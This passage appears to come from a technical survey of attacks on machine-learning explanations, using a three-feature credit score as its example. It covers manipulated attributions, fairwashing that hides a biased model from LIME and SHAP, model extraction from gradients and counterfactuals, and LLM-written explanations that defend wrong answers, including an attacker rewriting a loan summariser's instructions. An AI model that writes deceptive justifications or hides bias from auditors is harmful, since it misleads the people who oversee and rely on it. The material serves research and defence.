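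Attributions and counterfactuals can identify different features even in a model this simple. Debt has the largest negative share, but the smallest single-feature change that reverses the decision is a 0.10 increase in income, because income has the largest weight. Attributions also depend on the baseline. Against a typical approved applicant with the values (0.7, 0.8, 0.5), the shares become −0.16, −0.20 and −0.03, so income now counts against the applicant even though the model and the application have not changed.

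### Curvature and the stability of explanations

The gradient of the linear score is (0.8, −0.5, 0.3) for every applicant, so changing an application cannot change the gradient. A curved model's gradient varies from point to point. Suppose g is the gradient at the applicant's values and H is the matrix of second derivatives, which gives the rate at which each slope changes. A small input change δ then changes the gradient by about Hδ and the output by about g·δ + ½·δᵀHδ. An attacker who wants to distort the explanation therefore looks for a δ that makes Hδ large while the two output terms cancel or stay small.

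For example, suppose the credit score includes an extra term, 10·(x₃ − 0.4)². The term and its slope are both zero for this applicant, so the score is still −0.08 and the gradient is unchanged. If income then falls by 0.05 and repayment history rises by 0.05, the score is 0.36 − 0.60 + 0.135 + 0.025 = −0.08, as before, but the slope for repayment history rises from 0.3 to 1.3. Repayment history has changed from the least influential feature to the most influential, and a check on the score alone would not detect this change.

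*Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues, 2019) shows that tiny changes to an image can replace its explanation almost at will, and gives a geometric account of this weakness. All inputs with the same score form a surface, and the gradient at any point is perpendicular to that surface. Moving along the surface doesn't change the score, but the gradient changes direction wherever the surface bends. For a linear model the surface is flat, so the gradient always points the same way. In the altered credit score, the gradient turns by about 36 degrees.

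Their theorem limits how far it can turn. Let h be the gradient rescaled to length one, p and p₀ two inputs with the same score, d the length of the shortest path between them along the surface, and λ the largest curvature in the neighbourhood. Then

‖h(p) − h(p₀)‖ ≤ |λ|·d.

The path matters because two inputs can be close together in a straight line but far apart along a folded surface. Such inputs look nearly identical but can have very different explanations.

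Many neural networks use ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The surfaces of these networks consist of flat pieces that meet at sharp edges, where the curvature is infinite and the gradient jumps. Dombrowski and colleagues propose computing the explanation from a copy of the network that replaces ReLU with softplus, (1/β)·log(1 + e^(βx)). Softplus rounds off ReLU's corner, more so when β is smaller. The largest curvature is then at most β times a constant that depends on the network's weights. A β of around one worked well in their tests, and the method needs only one forward and one backward pass through the network. SmoothGrad, an older method, averages the gradients of noisy copies of the input, typically 10 to 50 of them. Dombrowski and colleagues prove that the two methods are closely related for a network with one layer, and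 they found similar results in deeper networks.

An attacker who knows about the smoothing can target the smoothed explanation instead, though both methods remained much harder to manipulate than the plain gradient. Smoothing also makes the explanation less faithful, because the bank would decide with the original network and explain with the smoothed copy, and the two differ most where the decision is most sensitive. The theorem does not cover ensembles of decision trees, which have no useful gradient.

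### Whether a counterfactual explanation is an adversarial example

Programs that search for counterfactual explanations and for adversarial examples can solve the same problem. They look for an input x′ that minimises

d(x, x′) + λ·d′(f(x′), y)

where d measures the distance from the original input x, d′ measures how far the model's output f(x′) is from the desired output y, and λ sets the balance between them. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, solved the problem for scores that are linear near the applicant. With suitable settings, a standard counterfactual method and two well-known attacks all arrive at the change (m/‖w‖²)·w, where w is the vector of weights and m is the shortfall in the score. For the refused applicant m is 0.08 and ‖w‖² is 0.98, so the change is roughly (0.065, −0.041, 0.024).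 This is the shortest route to approval in ordinary straight-line distance, and nothing in the numbers indicates whether an adviser or an attacker computed it.

When the settings differ, the gap between the methods has an upper bound that shrinks as the applicant's score approaches the target. Counterfactuals and attacks are therefore most alike for people who only just miss approval, who also have the most practical use for advice. Pawelczyk and colleagues compared the methods on income and bail data. The average rank correlation between the features changed by the two kinds of method was at least 0.90 when both used gradients or both kept to realistic data points, but fell as low as 0.63 when only one used gradients. To make the comparison fair, they let the counterfactual methods change every feature. A real lender would exclude age and other features that applicants can't change, which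 would probably lower the agreement.

Researchers disagree about how counterfactual explanations differ from adversarial examples. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, regard them as formally equivalent and say the difference is whether the changed features mean something to people, who can understand a change in debt but not a change in a thousand pixels. This fits images better than lending, where the features in an attack are just as meaningful as those in an explanation. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, argues that the main difference is whether the resulting label is correct. An adversarial example must be misclassified, but a counterfactual need not be. A classifier that never made mistakes would therefore have no adversarial examples, but it would still have counterfactuals, because there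 would always be a nearest input with a different label.

Freiesleben also describes a smaller difference in how close the new input must be to the original. An attacker only needs an input that is close enough, whereas a counterfactual has to be the closest input with a different output, because a more distant one may include unnecessary changes. For instance, if a suggested application differs from the original in both salary and gender, the applicant may conclude that gender mattered when changing the salary alone would have been enough.

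In Freiesleben's example, a loan applicant gets a loan by claiming two more pets than she has. The approval is wrong if she then defaults, but the bank can't know that when it approves the loan, and it never learns whether the people it refuses would have repaid. An applicant who falsifies the form but repays in full has not produced an adversarial example under this definition, which requires a wrong decision, although the bank would still call it fraud. To tell whether an applicant followed advice or attacked the model, the bank has to verify the facts on the form, because the size and direction of the change can be identical in both cases.

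A counterfactual that only just reaches the cut-off can also stop working when the model changes. Suppose the bank retrains on next year's loans and the weight on debt moves from −0.50 to −0.52. The applicant who lowered debt by 0.16 as advised now scores about −0.02, and the bank refuses again. A reduction of 0.20 would have been enough under both models. *ElliCE* (2026) presents a method that searches for counterfactuals that hold across many models of nearly equal accuracy, and accepts a larger change only if it makes the advice more reliable. Attackers also benefit from going further past the boundary because, as Freiesleben notes, such adversarial examples transfer better to other models.

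### Why robust models have clearer gradients

The usual way to make a neural network resist evasion is adversarial training. Each training step finds the small change to each example that most increases the model's error, then trains the model on the altered example. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) reports that gradient maps of image classifiers trained this way look much more like the objects in the pictures, while maps of ordinary classifiers look like noise. Its explanation is that people also ignore such small changes, so a model trained to ignore them has to rely on features that people can see.

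*On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (Etmann, Lunz and colleagues, 2019) gives part of this connection a precise form. It defines robustness as the distance from an input to the nearest point where the decision changes, and alignment as |x·g|/‖g‖, which is large when the input x and the gradient g point in similar directions. The two are equal in a linear model with no constant term. For the refused applicant, both are 0.08/0.99, or about 0.081, which is small because the application and the gradient are almost at right angles. In networks, constant terms and nonlinearity weaken the connection, and the theory gives only an upper limit on an estimate of robustness. That limit can be well above the estimate.

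To test the connection, Etmann and colleagues trained image models with different penalties on steep gradients and generated 1,000 adversarial examples for each. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, median alignment rose with median robustness. On handwritten digits, it rose and then levelled off. Etmann and colleagues warn against equating alignment with interpretability. For example, a digit's black background has the value zero, so a gradient there adds nothing to x·g even when the absence of a stroke identifies the digit. The results are even less informative about credit models, because a loan application has no visible shape for a gradient to match.

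Conversely, *On Saliency Maps and Adversarial Robustness* (2020) reports that using maps of each image's important pixels during training made classifiers more robust, and that finer maps helped more.

Robust training can reduce ordinary accuracy, and Tsipras and colleagues prove that in some settings it must. In their example, one strong feature matches the correct label 95% of the time, and many other features are each weakly related to it. Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, each shifted by 0.03 towards the correct label, with a standard deviation of 1. Their average then predicts the label correctly more than 99% of the time. An attacker who can move every feature by 0.06 can reverse those shifts, reducing the average's accuracy to below 1%. The same attacker barely affects the strong feature, because its values are +1 or −1.

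The theorem covers every classifier for these data. A classifier with an ordinary error rate of δ can have at most 19δ accuracy under attack, so 99% ordinary accuracy allows at most 19% under attack, and 96% allows at most 76%. A model that uses only the strong feature gets 95% in both conditions. More training examples would not remove this limit, because it comes from the distribution of the data, but other distributions may not have it. In experiments by Tsipras and colleagues, adversarial training improved ordinary accuracy when training examples were scarce and reduced it when they were plentiful.

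*Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (2024), a later review, still describes a typical trade-off between accuracy and robustness, although it uses "robustness" broadly to mean steady performance in difficult conditions. The clearer gradients also do not rule out the trade-off between robustness and explainability that Vassilev and colleagues list, because a readable gradient map of an image classifier is only one kind of explanation.

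### Limits on feature attribution

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the model's output minus its average output over the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's function. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the gradient along a straight line from the baseline to the input.

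The theorem assumes that the feature varies continuously around the applicant's value and that the baseline includes cases outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough for any behaviour inside the neighbourhood to occur with many different behaviours outside it. Neural networks of moderate size meet this last condition.

Suppose a validator uses an attribution to decide whether raising an applicant's income would raise or lower their score. The validator has one success rate for models where the score rises and another for models where it falls. The theorem shows that, in the worst case over the model class, these two rates add up to at most 1, which is no better than tossing a coin.

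An example with one feature, income, shows why. The applicant's income is 1 and the baseline is 0. In one model, the score is 0.4 times income. In another, the score rises from 0 to 0.6 at an income of 0.8, then falls to 0.4 at an income of 1. Both models give income an attribution of 0.4, because both scores go from 0 at the baseline to 0.4 at the applicant. But near the applicant's income, earning more increases the score in the first model and lowers it in the second. The attribution doesn't reflect this difference because it combines the model's behaviour near the applicant with its behaviour far away.

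This is a worst-case result, and real training might avoid such models. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained small neural networks on five tabular datasets, one of them on credit approval, and three image datasets. They tested whether explanation methods could identify the direction in which a feature should move and whether the output was sensitive to it. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. LIME, plain gradients and SmoothGrad sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method was reliable on images.

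The theorems still allow several ways to learn how a model behaves. Attributions recover the behaviour of linear models exactly, and gradients are reliable for sufficiently small changes. Someone who can query the model can also change a feature and observe the result. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 queries would detect whether a smooth model responds to small changes in ten features, with more than 90% sensitivity and no false alarms. A bank can easily run 20,000 queries on its own model, although the number required grows exponentially with the number of features considered together.

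The theorem's legal effect depends on the purpose of the explanation. A US refusal notice does not state what would happen if a fact changed, so the theorem does not directly undermine it. To give the kind of counterfactual statement suggested in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a lender should run the changed application through the model rather than infer the result from SHAP values.

Bilodeau and colleagues also cite a proof by Fokkema and colleagues that the stability of explanations can conflict with the quality of their advice. Near a decision boundary, two similar applicants may need to change a feature in opposite directions. An explanation that varies smoothly between them can be wrong for someone in the middle, so making explanations more stable can make the advice worse for borderline applicants.

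### Models that agree on decisions and differ on reasons

Theoretical work in 2026 has turned to groups of models with nearly equal accuracy. Suppose the bank records both the income an applicant states and the income it infers from salary payments, and that the two match for honest applicants. One model puts the whole weight of 0.8 on stated income, and another puts it on inferred income. The models make the same decisions on ordinary data but rank the two features in opposite orders. They are also open to different attacks, because an applicant who overstates income on the form changes only the first model's score. A validator could find this difference by checking the attributions, but not by checking accuracy on past loans.

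Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) generalise the point about rankings in *The Attribution Impossibility*. They prove that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking can simultaneously reflect each model, stay the same after retraining and put all the features in order. If two good models rank a pair of features in opposite orders, no single ranking can match both. They found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. Their remedy is to average SHAP values over at least 25 retrained models and report interchangeable features as tied.

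The core result is sound but narrower than the preprint claims. In the preprint's example of a credit model, income and the debt-to-income ratio swap places about half the time, but an even split requires features with equivalent roles, and it is not obvious that these two qualify. The preprint also wrongly credits Bilodeau and colleagues with proving that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, although SHAP has both. The proposed remedy, averaging over 25 models, may not satisfy Regulation B, which requires the reasons a creditor actually used. The average does not supply those reasons if the bank runs only one model.

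*Data geometry preserves prediction but reshapes explanation* (2026) finds that explanations can also disagree because of how an analyst measures distance between cases. Different measures can give similar accuracy but explanations that are not interchangeable, so the paper recommends that model reports state which measure was used. Similarly, in the credit example, the smallest change to one feature, the smallest straight-line change and an equal change to every feature are three different routes to approval.

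### The case for interpretable models

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that organisations should avoid these problems by using models that people can follow directly, because explaining an opaque model after training is likely to perpetuate bad practice. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) adds that developers of high-stakes models should always aim for an interpretable model as accurate as the opaque alternative. It says that most people never try to build one, and that it is unclear whether an opaque model is ever necessary. The impossibility results strengthen this case because Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem does not apply to linear models, which also have no curvature for an attacker to exploit.

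The usual objection to interpretable models is that they are less accurate, but Rudin's position implies that many organisations use opaque models without checking how much accuracy they gain. A bank can measure the difference for its own portfolio by training both kinds of model and comparing them on held-back loans. The difference may be small for a few hundred well-defined financial features. An interpretable model is much harder to build for images or free text, where a single pixel or word means little.

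Bilodeau and colleagues also conclude that repeated queries can answer a precisely stated question about an opaque model without any attribution method. This works for a bank's narrow questions, such as whether a smaller loan would have led to approval. It is less useful to a validator who does not yet know what to ask, but who may notice an unexpected weight in a readable formula.

Interpretability also leaves some fairness questions open. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, describe a model that approves two applicants who differ only in their protected group, but counts debt more heavily against one of them. They argue that post-hoc explanations cannot certify that a model's reasoning is fair without causal assumptions. A scorecard would show the unequal weights directly, but not whether postcode carries information about ethnicity,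 which depends on how people come to live where they do.

An interpretable model does not resist evasion either. The three-feature score is completely transparent, and an attacker can defeat it by changing each entry by 0.05. Publishing the weights gives attackers white-box knowledge, but a bank can use an interpretable model without publishing it. Its validators and supervisors can read the weights, while a refused applicant receives only the reasons for one decision. Whichever kind of model the bank chooses, it has to protect the inputs, for example by checking stated income against salary payments.

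## Experiments on explanations under attack

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, were the first to show that someone can change the explanation of a neural network's prediction without changing the prediction. They searched for changes to a photograph that would alter the explanation as much as possible while keeping the predicted label and going unnoticed by a person. They had white-box access to the network, including its gradients.

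The experiments tested attacks on gradient maps, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, which traces the output back through the network's layers and compares it with the output for a reference image. The main test used 512 ImageNet photographs that the network classified correctly. All three methods were vulnerable, though Integrated Gradients was the hardest to attack. In one example, the network recognised a trailer truck before and after the image was altered, but the explanation moved from the truck to a cloud above it.

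When Ghorbani and colleagues randomly raised or lowered every pixel by 8 brightness levels, on average fewer than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels stayed in the top 1,000. Deliberate attacks changed the explanations much more. The effect of random noise matters to organisations that do not expect an attacker, because ordinary measurement error might also change which inputs appear important.

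The same experiments covered influence functions, which explain a prediction by identifying the training examples that affected it most. Across 200 pictures of roses and sunflowers, only two of the five most influential training images stayed in the top five after an attack, on average. In one case, the attack increased the network's confidence that a picture showed a sunflower but changed the explanation from pictures of sunflowers to pictures of roses. A bank that used this method to show validators which past loans most influenced a score could face the same problem.

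Ghorbani and colleagues do not conclude that the explanation methods are broken. A gradient map correctly describes the network's sensitivity at both the original image and the altered one, and the two maps differ because the network responds differently at the two points. An unstable explanation can therefore be faithful, and a validator who finds instability has learned something about the model as well as the explanation tool.

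These attacks are probably harder on a credit model, which has far fewer inputs than an image classifier. Ghorbani and colleagues show that, for a simple curved model, the amount an attack can change a feature's relative importance grows with the sum of the absolute weights. If all the weights are equal and the weight vector has length one, this sum is the square root of the number of inputs. It is about 387 for a photograph with 150,000 input values, 55 for a small image with 3,072, and 4.5 for a credit model with 20 features. In the experiments, explanations of small images were more stable than those of large ones, which fits this pattern. A model with few inputs can still be vulnerable if it curves sharply in a single feature, as in the three-feature credit score with the extra term.

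### Measures of explanation stability

That credit score also illustrates how researchers measure a change in an explanation. After the small change to the application, the slope for repayment history was 1.3 instead of 0.3, and those for income and debt were still 0.8 and −0.5. Ranking the features by the absolute size of their slopes gives these results:

| Measure | What changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
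| Output change | Score is −0.08 before and after | 0 |
| Rank correlation | Income, debt, history became history, income, debt | −0.5 |
| Overlap of the top feature | History replaced income | 0 of 1 |
| Overlap of the top two | Income stayed and history replaced debt | 1 of 2 |
| Total change | 1.0, divided by the original total of 1.6 | 62.5% |

Rank correlation is 1 when the order is unchanged and −1 when it is reversed. It counts every feature, so in a model with hundreds of inputs it can fall because unimportant features have changed places. The overlap of top features is closer to what a refused applicant sees, since a refusal notice lists only a few reasons. For images, Ghorbani and colleagues found that how far the map's centre of mass moved best matched what people notice. Random noise led to low overlap but hardly changed the map's overall shape.

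A tool that gave every applicant the same reasons would get a perfect score on all of these stability measures, but its explanations would be useless. The bank therefore has to test faithfulness separately. It should also choose a stability measure and an acceptable limit before it sees the results.

### How much access an attacker needs

*eXIAA* presents an attack that needs only the model's predictions and explanations and alters the image in a single step. The paper responds to a common objection to this research, that few real attackers have a model's weights or can refine an attack over hundreds of steps.

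The experiments used images from 500 ImageNet classes and two pretrained networks, ResNet-18 and the more recent ViT-B16. They measured the total change in the explanation as a percentage of the original. On this scale, two explanations with equal total weight and no important pixels in common would differ by 200%. At one moderate setting, the attack changed the SHAP-based explanations of ViT-B16 by 109%, while random noise changed them by 56%. For ResNet-18, the attack caused a 53% change and random noise 50%. Confidence in the original prediction changed by about 2.4% on average for both networks.

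The evidence is therefore much stronger for ViT-B16. On ResNet-18, random noise changed the SHAP-based explanations more than the attack did whenever the attack altered only a small part of the image. Noise disturbed the predictions less than the attack did. ViT-B16's predictions were more stable than ResNet-18's, but its explanations were less stable, so a bank cannot assume that a model that resists evasion also has reliable explanations.

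The attack in *eXIAA* still requires access to the model's confidence in each class and to full attributions for images the attacker chooses. *SoK*, the 2026 survey of privacy attacks, notes that researchers use "black-box" both for systems that return only a label and for systems that return a complete gradient. A loan applicant who receives a few written reasons has far less information than the attacker in *eXIAA*. That paper suggests that its method would extend to tabular data but reports tests only on images, and an altered loan application would also have to remain plausible.

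An applicant also has little reason to change the explanation for a refusal that still stands. A fraudster who has obtained a false approval has more reason to manipulate the explanation, because one that looks normal could keep a loan officer from investigating. *EnsembleSHAP* (2026) calls such attacks explanation-preserving, and notes that most theory on robust attribution covers only the opposite case, where the prediction stays fixed and the explanation changes. A bank that ran only Ghorbani and colleagues' tests would miss explanation-preserving attacks.

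The objection about access is therefore reasonable for outsiders who attack a credit model. It is weaker for an employee with the model file, and it does not apply to the organisation that owns the model.

### Audits when the owner controls the model

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, showed that an owner can build a racially biased model whose LIME and SHAP explanations look unbiased. A clean report from either method is therefore weak evidence of fairness, especially if the audited organisation produced it. Popoola and Sheppard regard such concealment, known as fairwashing, as a structural risk of all post-hoc explanations rather than an unusual attack. They propose an audit that begins with automated measures and ends with people checking whether they can understand the explanations.

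An auditor who can only query the model has to trust that it scores an auditor's queries the same way as customers' applications. More access can reduce the risk. With the model file and the decision logs, the auditor can rerun past applications and check that the scores match those the bank acted on. A mismatch would suggest that the bank supplied a different model for the audit. The auditor can also read the training code and examine how the model handles the protected feature.

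Regulators may not have this access. Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rule of Thumb*, read Article 74 of the EU AI Act as giving enforcement authorities access to a high-risk system's training, validation and test data sets. The authorities can obtain source code only in limited circumstances, for example when the provider's testing records have proved insufficient. They normally have no right to run new cases through the model.

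Outside auditors sometimes get around this by training a mimic, a second model that imitates the recorded outputs of the first, and explaining the mimic instead. Rawal and colleagues repeated an audit of Amazon's product rankings by the news organisation The Markup. They trained five mimics with accuracies between 69% and 72%. Every mimic relied most on whether a product was an Amazon brand, but the next most important features differed from mimic to mimic. A company could dispute the less certain findings by blaming the auditor's choice of mimic.

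The choice of explanation method also matters. LIME and the usual versions of SHAP query the model with artificial cases, which may combine features in ways no real applicant would. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, links the methods' exposure to manipulation to these cases. Some versions of SHAP stay closer to real data, but they need either an estimate of which feature combinations are realistic or a causal model. Rawal and colleagues consider both harder to build than the original classifier. A bank might be able to make the estimate for a few dozen familiar financial features, but doing so for free text would be much harder.

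### A test of explanations from recorded decisions

Rule of Thumb, the method that Rawal and colleagues propose, avoids artificial cases by using only recorded inputs and outputs. It approximates the model's output C(x) with

C(x) ≈ F(G + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ))

where G is a constant, each fⱼ is a function of one feature, and F converts the total to a probability. While fitting these functions, the program repeatedly hides a random selection of features, so the remaining ones have to predict the output as well as they can. The value fⱼ(xⱼ) is then the feature's importance for that applicant. It measures how much knowing this fact should change an observer's prediction of the model's output, whereas SHAP measures how the output changes when the program substitutes other values.

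Rawal and colleagues tested resistance to manipulation by recreating the biased models of Slack and colleagues on two criminal justice datasets and one credit dataset. The sensitive feature was race in the criminal justice datasets and gender in the credit dataset. Each model also had one or two "foil" features, which were meant to appear important in the explanations. The models were designed to mislead LIME in half of the ten experiments and SHAP in the other half.

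Rule of Thumb ranked the sensitive feature first in more than 89% of cases in every experiment, and in all cases in six experiments. LIME and SHAP ranked it first in at most 5% of cases, with one exception, where they still ranked a foil first more often than the sensitive feature.

The results do not show that Rule of Thumb is immune to attacks in general. The biased models were simple rules based only on the sensitive feature, so it predicted their decisions extremely well. A real lender's model would probably mix a small amount of bias with many legitimate factors. The experiments also used attacks designed for LIME and SHAP, and none designed for Rule of Thumb. An organisation that supplied an incomplete or false decision log could distort the explanations from any method that relies on it.

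The additive formula itself approximates the model, despite the claim that the method needs no mimic. Each feature has a single function, so the formula cannot show that a model counts debt more heavily against one group than another. A feature can also seem important because it predicts the decisions, even if the model never uses it. Rawal and colleagues count this as an advantage, because an auditor can include ethnicity and look for a relationship with the decisions even when the model does not receive it. But it makes the method unsuitable on its own for a US refusal notice, which must state the factors the creditor actually used.

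Its speed makes it practical for large decision logs. In a test on court judgments, run without a graphics processor, the first explanation took 1,160 seconds and each later one took less than 0.1 milliseconds. SHAP averaged 1,320 seconds per explanation.

### Cross-checks between methods

Comparing explanation methods is useful only if they have different weaknesses. Both LIME and SHAP gave misleading explanations of the models in these experiments, so their agreement would have falsely reassured an auditor. An auditor would do better to compare SHAP with a method based on recorded decisions, then change the protected feature on real applications and check whether the score changes. This last test does not require an attribution method, but it misses discrimination through a proxy such as postcode.

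Explanation methods can disagree even when no one has tampered with the model. For one patient in an ordinary diabetes model, age lowered the predicted risk according to Rule of Thumb but raised it according to SHAP. Glucose was the most important feature under both methods. The methods measure different things, so an auditor should treat a conflict as a reason to examine the model more closely.

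An audit's summary of explanations can also hide a problem. *SHLIME* (2025), which proposes a countermeasure to the attack, reproduces a measure from Slack and colleagues that counts how often each feature ranks among the three most important. Gender could rank fourth for every applicant and never be counted. The auditor should therefore look at the protected feature's full range of importance values.

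### Persuasive explanations of wrong answers

An attacker can target users by editing the text that accompanies a recommendation, without changing the model. *When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) studied whether a persuasive explanation keeps people trusting a wrong answer. The 205 participants came from a US university and an online work platform. Each saw 40 multiple-choice questions, each with an AI system's answer and an explanation written by a language model. Ten answers were correct and came with valid explanations, while the other 30 were wrong and came with explanations that defended the error. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 and said what they based it on.

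In about 65% of cases, participants said they relied on the explanation. In those cases, average trust was 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for correct ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. When participants relied on what they already knew, they trusted wrong answers much less than correct ones.

| Ratings included | Wrong answers | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Trust based on the explanation | 4.53 | 4.59 |
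| Trust based on prior knowledge | 4.47 | 5.76 |
| Easy questions | 3.69 | 4.98 |
| Biology, medicine and health | 5.10 | 4.76 |
| Business and management | 5.07 | 4.56 |
| Mathematics and logic | 3.95 | 4.98 |
| Politics and history | 3.71 | 5.00 |
| Social sciences and law | 3.92 | 5.04 |

The study's main finding is that the two averages in the first row are nearly equal, but that row covers only part of the data. Across all the questions, trust was about 0.37 points higher for correct answers. Participants named the basis for their trust after seeing the answer, so those who noticed an error may have credited their own knowledge. That would leave mostly unnoticed errors in the explanation group and bring its two averages closer together.

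The effect was weak on easy questions and in mathematics, law and history, where participants trusted wrong answers about a point less than correct ones. On difficult questions, they trusted wrong answers slightly more, by 0.20 points. Participants with less formal education and those aged 18 to 24 were worse at distinguishing correct answers from wrong ones. Trust fell gradually over the session, from about 4.9 to 4.5.

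Fan and colleagues report that explanations were most persuasive when they resembled expert writing, with citations or statistics and a neutral tone. Flattery and emotional language were generally less persuasive. The study's ranking of the 126 specific combinations of style and content is less reliable. If ratings were spread evenly, each combination would have about 49 ratings of wrong answers and 16 of correct ones, few enough that some would rank near the top by chance. The main analysis also treats each participant's 40 ratings as independent, which can make differences look more certain than they are.

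Every answer came with an explanation, so the study doesn't show how much people would have trusted the same wrong answers without one. It measured how much people said they trusted the advice, not whether they acted on it, and the participants were not professionals responsible for the outcome. A loan officer may know more about lending than these participants knew about the test questions, but may also see many correct recommendations and become less watchful than someone who receives wrong answers three-quarters of the time.

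For the imaginary bank, the closest risk comes from a language model that writes a summary for the loan officer. An attacker who changed its instructions or intercepted its text could make a poor application sound persuasive without changing the credit score. Fan and colleagues suggest that software check every figure and citation in an explanation and mark those it cannot verify. They also suggest limiting how freely the model can phrase its explanations. They tested neither measure, but the first addresses the type of evidence participants found most convincing.

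### Defences for explanations

Smoothing, the defence Dombrowski and colleagues tested, suits neural networks when an attacker can alter the inputs but not the model. It does not stop an owner from concealing bias or an intruder from rewriting the text an officer reads.

Explanation-aware training changes the model itself by penalising not only wrong predictions, as ordinary training does, but also large changes in an explanation caused by small changes to the input. Ghorbani and colleagues suggested a related approach, training networks to be less nonlinear, but did not test it. *eXIAA* likewise leaves open whether further training on its altered images would help. A bank that tries explanation-aware training should tell its validators, because stable explanations are less informative about a model trained to produce them.

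Averaging several explanation methods makes sense if an attacker can mislead one of them but not the others. In the experiments on biased models, however, an average of LIME and SHAP would have combined two misleading results. The methods also use different scales and baselines, so their average may have no clear meaning. Showing the results side by side preserves the disagreements that an auditor needs to see.

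Certified bounds offer the strongest guarantee, a proof that no input change within a stated size can alter an explanation by more than a stated amount. *EnsembleSHAP* develops a certified attribution method for classifiers that combine predictions made from many random subsets of the features. The bank would have to use a classifier of this type and accept any loss of accuracy. It would also have to choose a size limit that reflects what a real applicant could change, since a bound on tiny changes offers little protection against someone who can overstate their income by half. The bound covers only changes to the input, so the bank still needs access controls and decision logs to guard against someone replacing the model or editing the explanation afterwards.

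## Experiments on what explanations reveal to an attacker

An accurate explanation can help an attacker even if nobody has tampered with it, because it contains information about the model that the decision alone does not. In the three-feature credit example, suppose the attacker knows that the score is linear but not the weights or the intercept b, a constant the bank adds to every score:

z = w₁·x₁ + w₂·x₂ + w₃·x₃ + b

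The formula has four unknowns, so four suitably chosen scores are enough to solve it. An application with zero for every feature returns b, and three more applications, each with one feature set to 1, return b plus one of the weights. If the bank also supplies the gradient, one application is enough, because the gradient, (0.8, −0.5, 0.3), is the weights. For the refused applicant, these weights contribute −0.08 to the score, and the whole score is −0.08, so b is zero. A linear model with 200 features would take 201 scores, or one score with its gradient.

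A counterfactual explanation can reveal almost as much. If the bank suggests the shortest straight-line route to approval, (0.065, −0.041, 0.024), the change points in the same direction as the weights and takes the applicant exactly to the cut-off. An attacker who knows how the bank chose it can predict every approval and refusal, though not the scores. If the bank instead suggests the smallest single-feature change, a 0.10 rise in income, the attacker learns only that one point lies on the boundary and that no feature has a larger weight than income. *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (2026) finds that, for linear models in general, the number of queries an attacker needs depends on the distance measure and on how robust the counterfactuals are.

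### Copying networks from gradients

Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, extended the argument to neural networks with one hidden layer of h units:

f(x) = Σ wᵢ·max(Aᵢ·x, 0)

Here Aᵢ is the vector of input weights for hidden unit i, and wᵢ is that unit's weight in the output. The proof assumes that every Aᵢ has length one, that no two lie along the same line, and that none is a linear combination of the others. The first two assumptions don't limit which networks the proof covers, because rescaling or merging units can satisfy them. The third rules out networks with more hidden units than inputs. The attacker must also be able to choose any input and receive the exact output and gradient.

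Such a network is linear within each region of the input space, so its gradient changes only where a hidden unit switches on or off. The algorithm searches along a random line for these jumps. Each jump equals one unit's weights, apart from the sign, and the algorithm then finds the signs by solving a set of linear equations. With high probability, the attacker recovers an equivalent network from a number of queries proportional to h·log h, regardless of the number of inputs. Without gradients, the attacker needs a number of queries at least proportional to h times the number of inputs. For example, a network with 20 inputs and 10 hidden units has about 210 parameters, and each query returns 21 numbers with a gradient but only one without.

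In experiments on larger networks, Milli and colleagues trained a copy to match both the outputs and the gradients. For a network that reads handwritten digits, the copy reached 95% accuracy after 10 gradient queries or 1,000 ordinary queries. For the same type of network on small photographs, the numbers of queries were 100 and 10,000. For two deeper networks, using gradients reduced the number of queries only about tenfold. SmoothGrad makes explanations harder to manipulate but made practically no difference to extraction, so a defence against falsified explanations may do nothing to stop a model from being copied.

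Later work confirmed that explanations reduce the number of queries needed to copy a model, but the totals can still be so large that a service would almost certainly notice them. *SoK*, the 2026 survey of privacy attacks, describes an attack by Miura and colleagues that needs no real images. The copied model reached 81% accuracy on small photographs after 2.5 million gradient queries, while an earlier method without explanations needed 20 million.

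### Copying models from counterfactuals

Lenders are more likely to give applicants counterfactuals than gradients. Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020), in *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations*, attacked neural networks trained on US census incomes (Adult), Florida criminal records (COMPAS) and Taiwanese credit card accounts (Default Credit). The attacker received a prediction and one counterfactual for each query, and used both to train a copy of the network. Fidelity is the share of test cases on which the copy and the original agree. In the results below, the attacker did not know the network's architecture.

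| Dataset and attacker's knowledge | 100 queries | 250 queries | 500 queries | 1,000 queries | Predictions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, has similar records | 89.0% | 92.2% | 93.4% | 94.9% | 81.3% (8,059 queries) |
| Adult, knows each feature's distribution | 86.2% | 90.0% | 92.1% | 93.5% | – |
| Adult, knows nothing about the data | 81.6% | 83.4% | 84.6% | 84.6% | – |
| COMPAS, has similar records | 89.1% | 90.1% | 92.9% | 93.4% | 85.0% (1,192 queries) |
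| Default Credit, has similar records | 96.9% | 97.5% | 97.9% | 98.0% | 88.5% (4,948 queries) |

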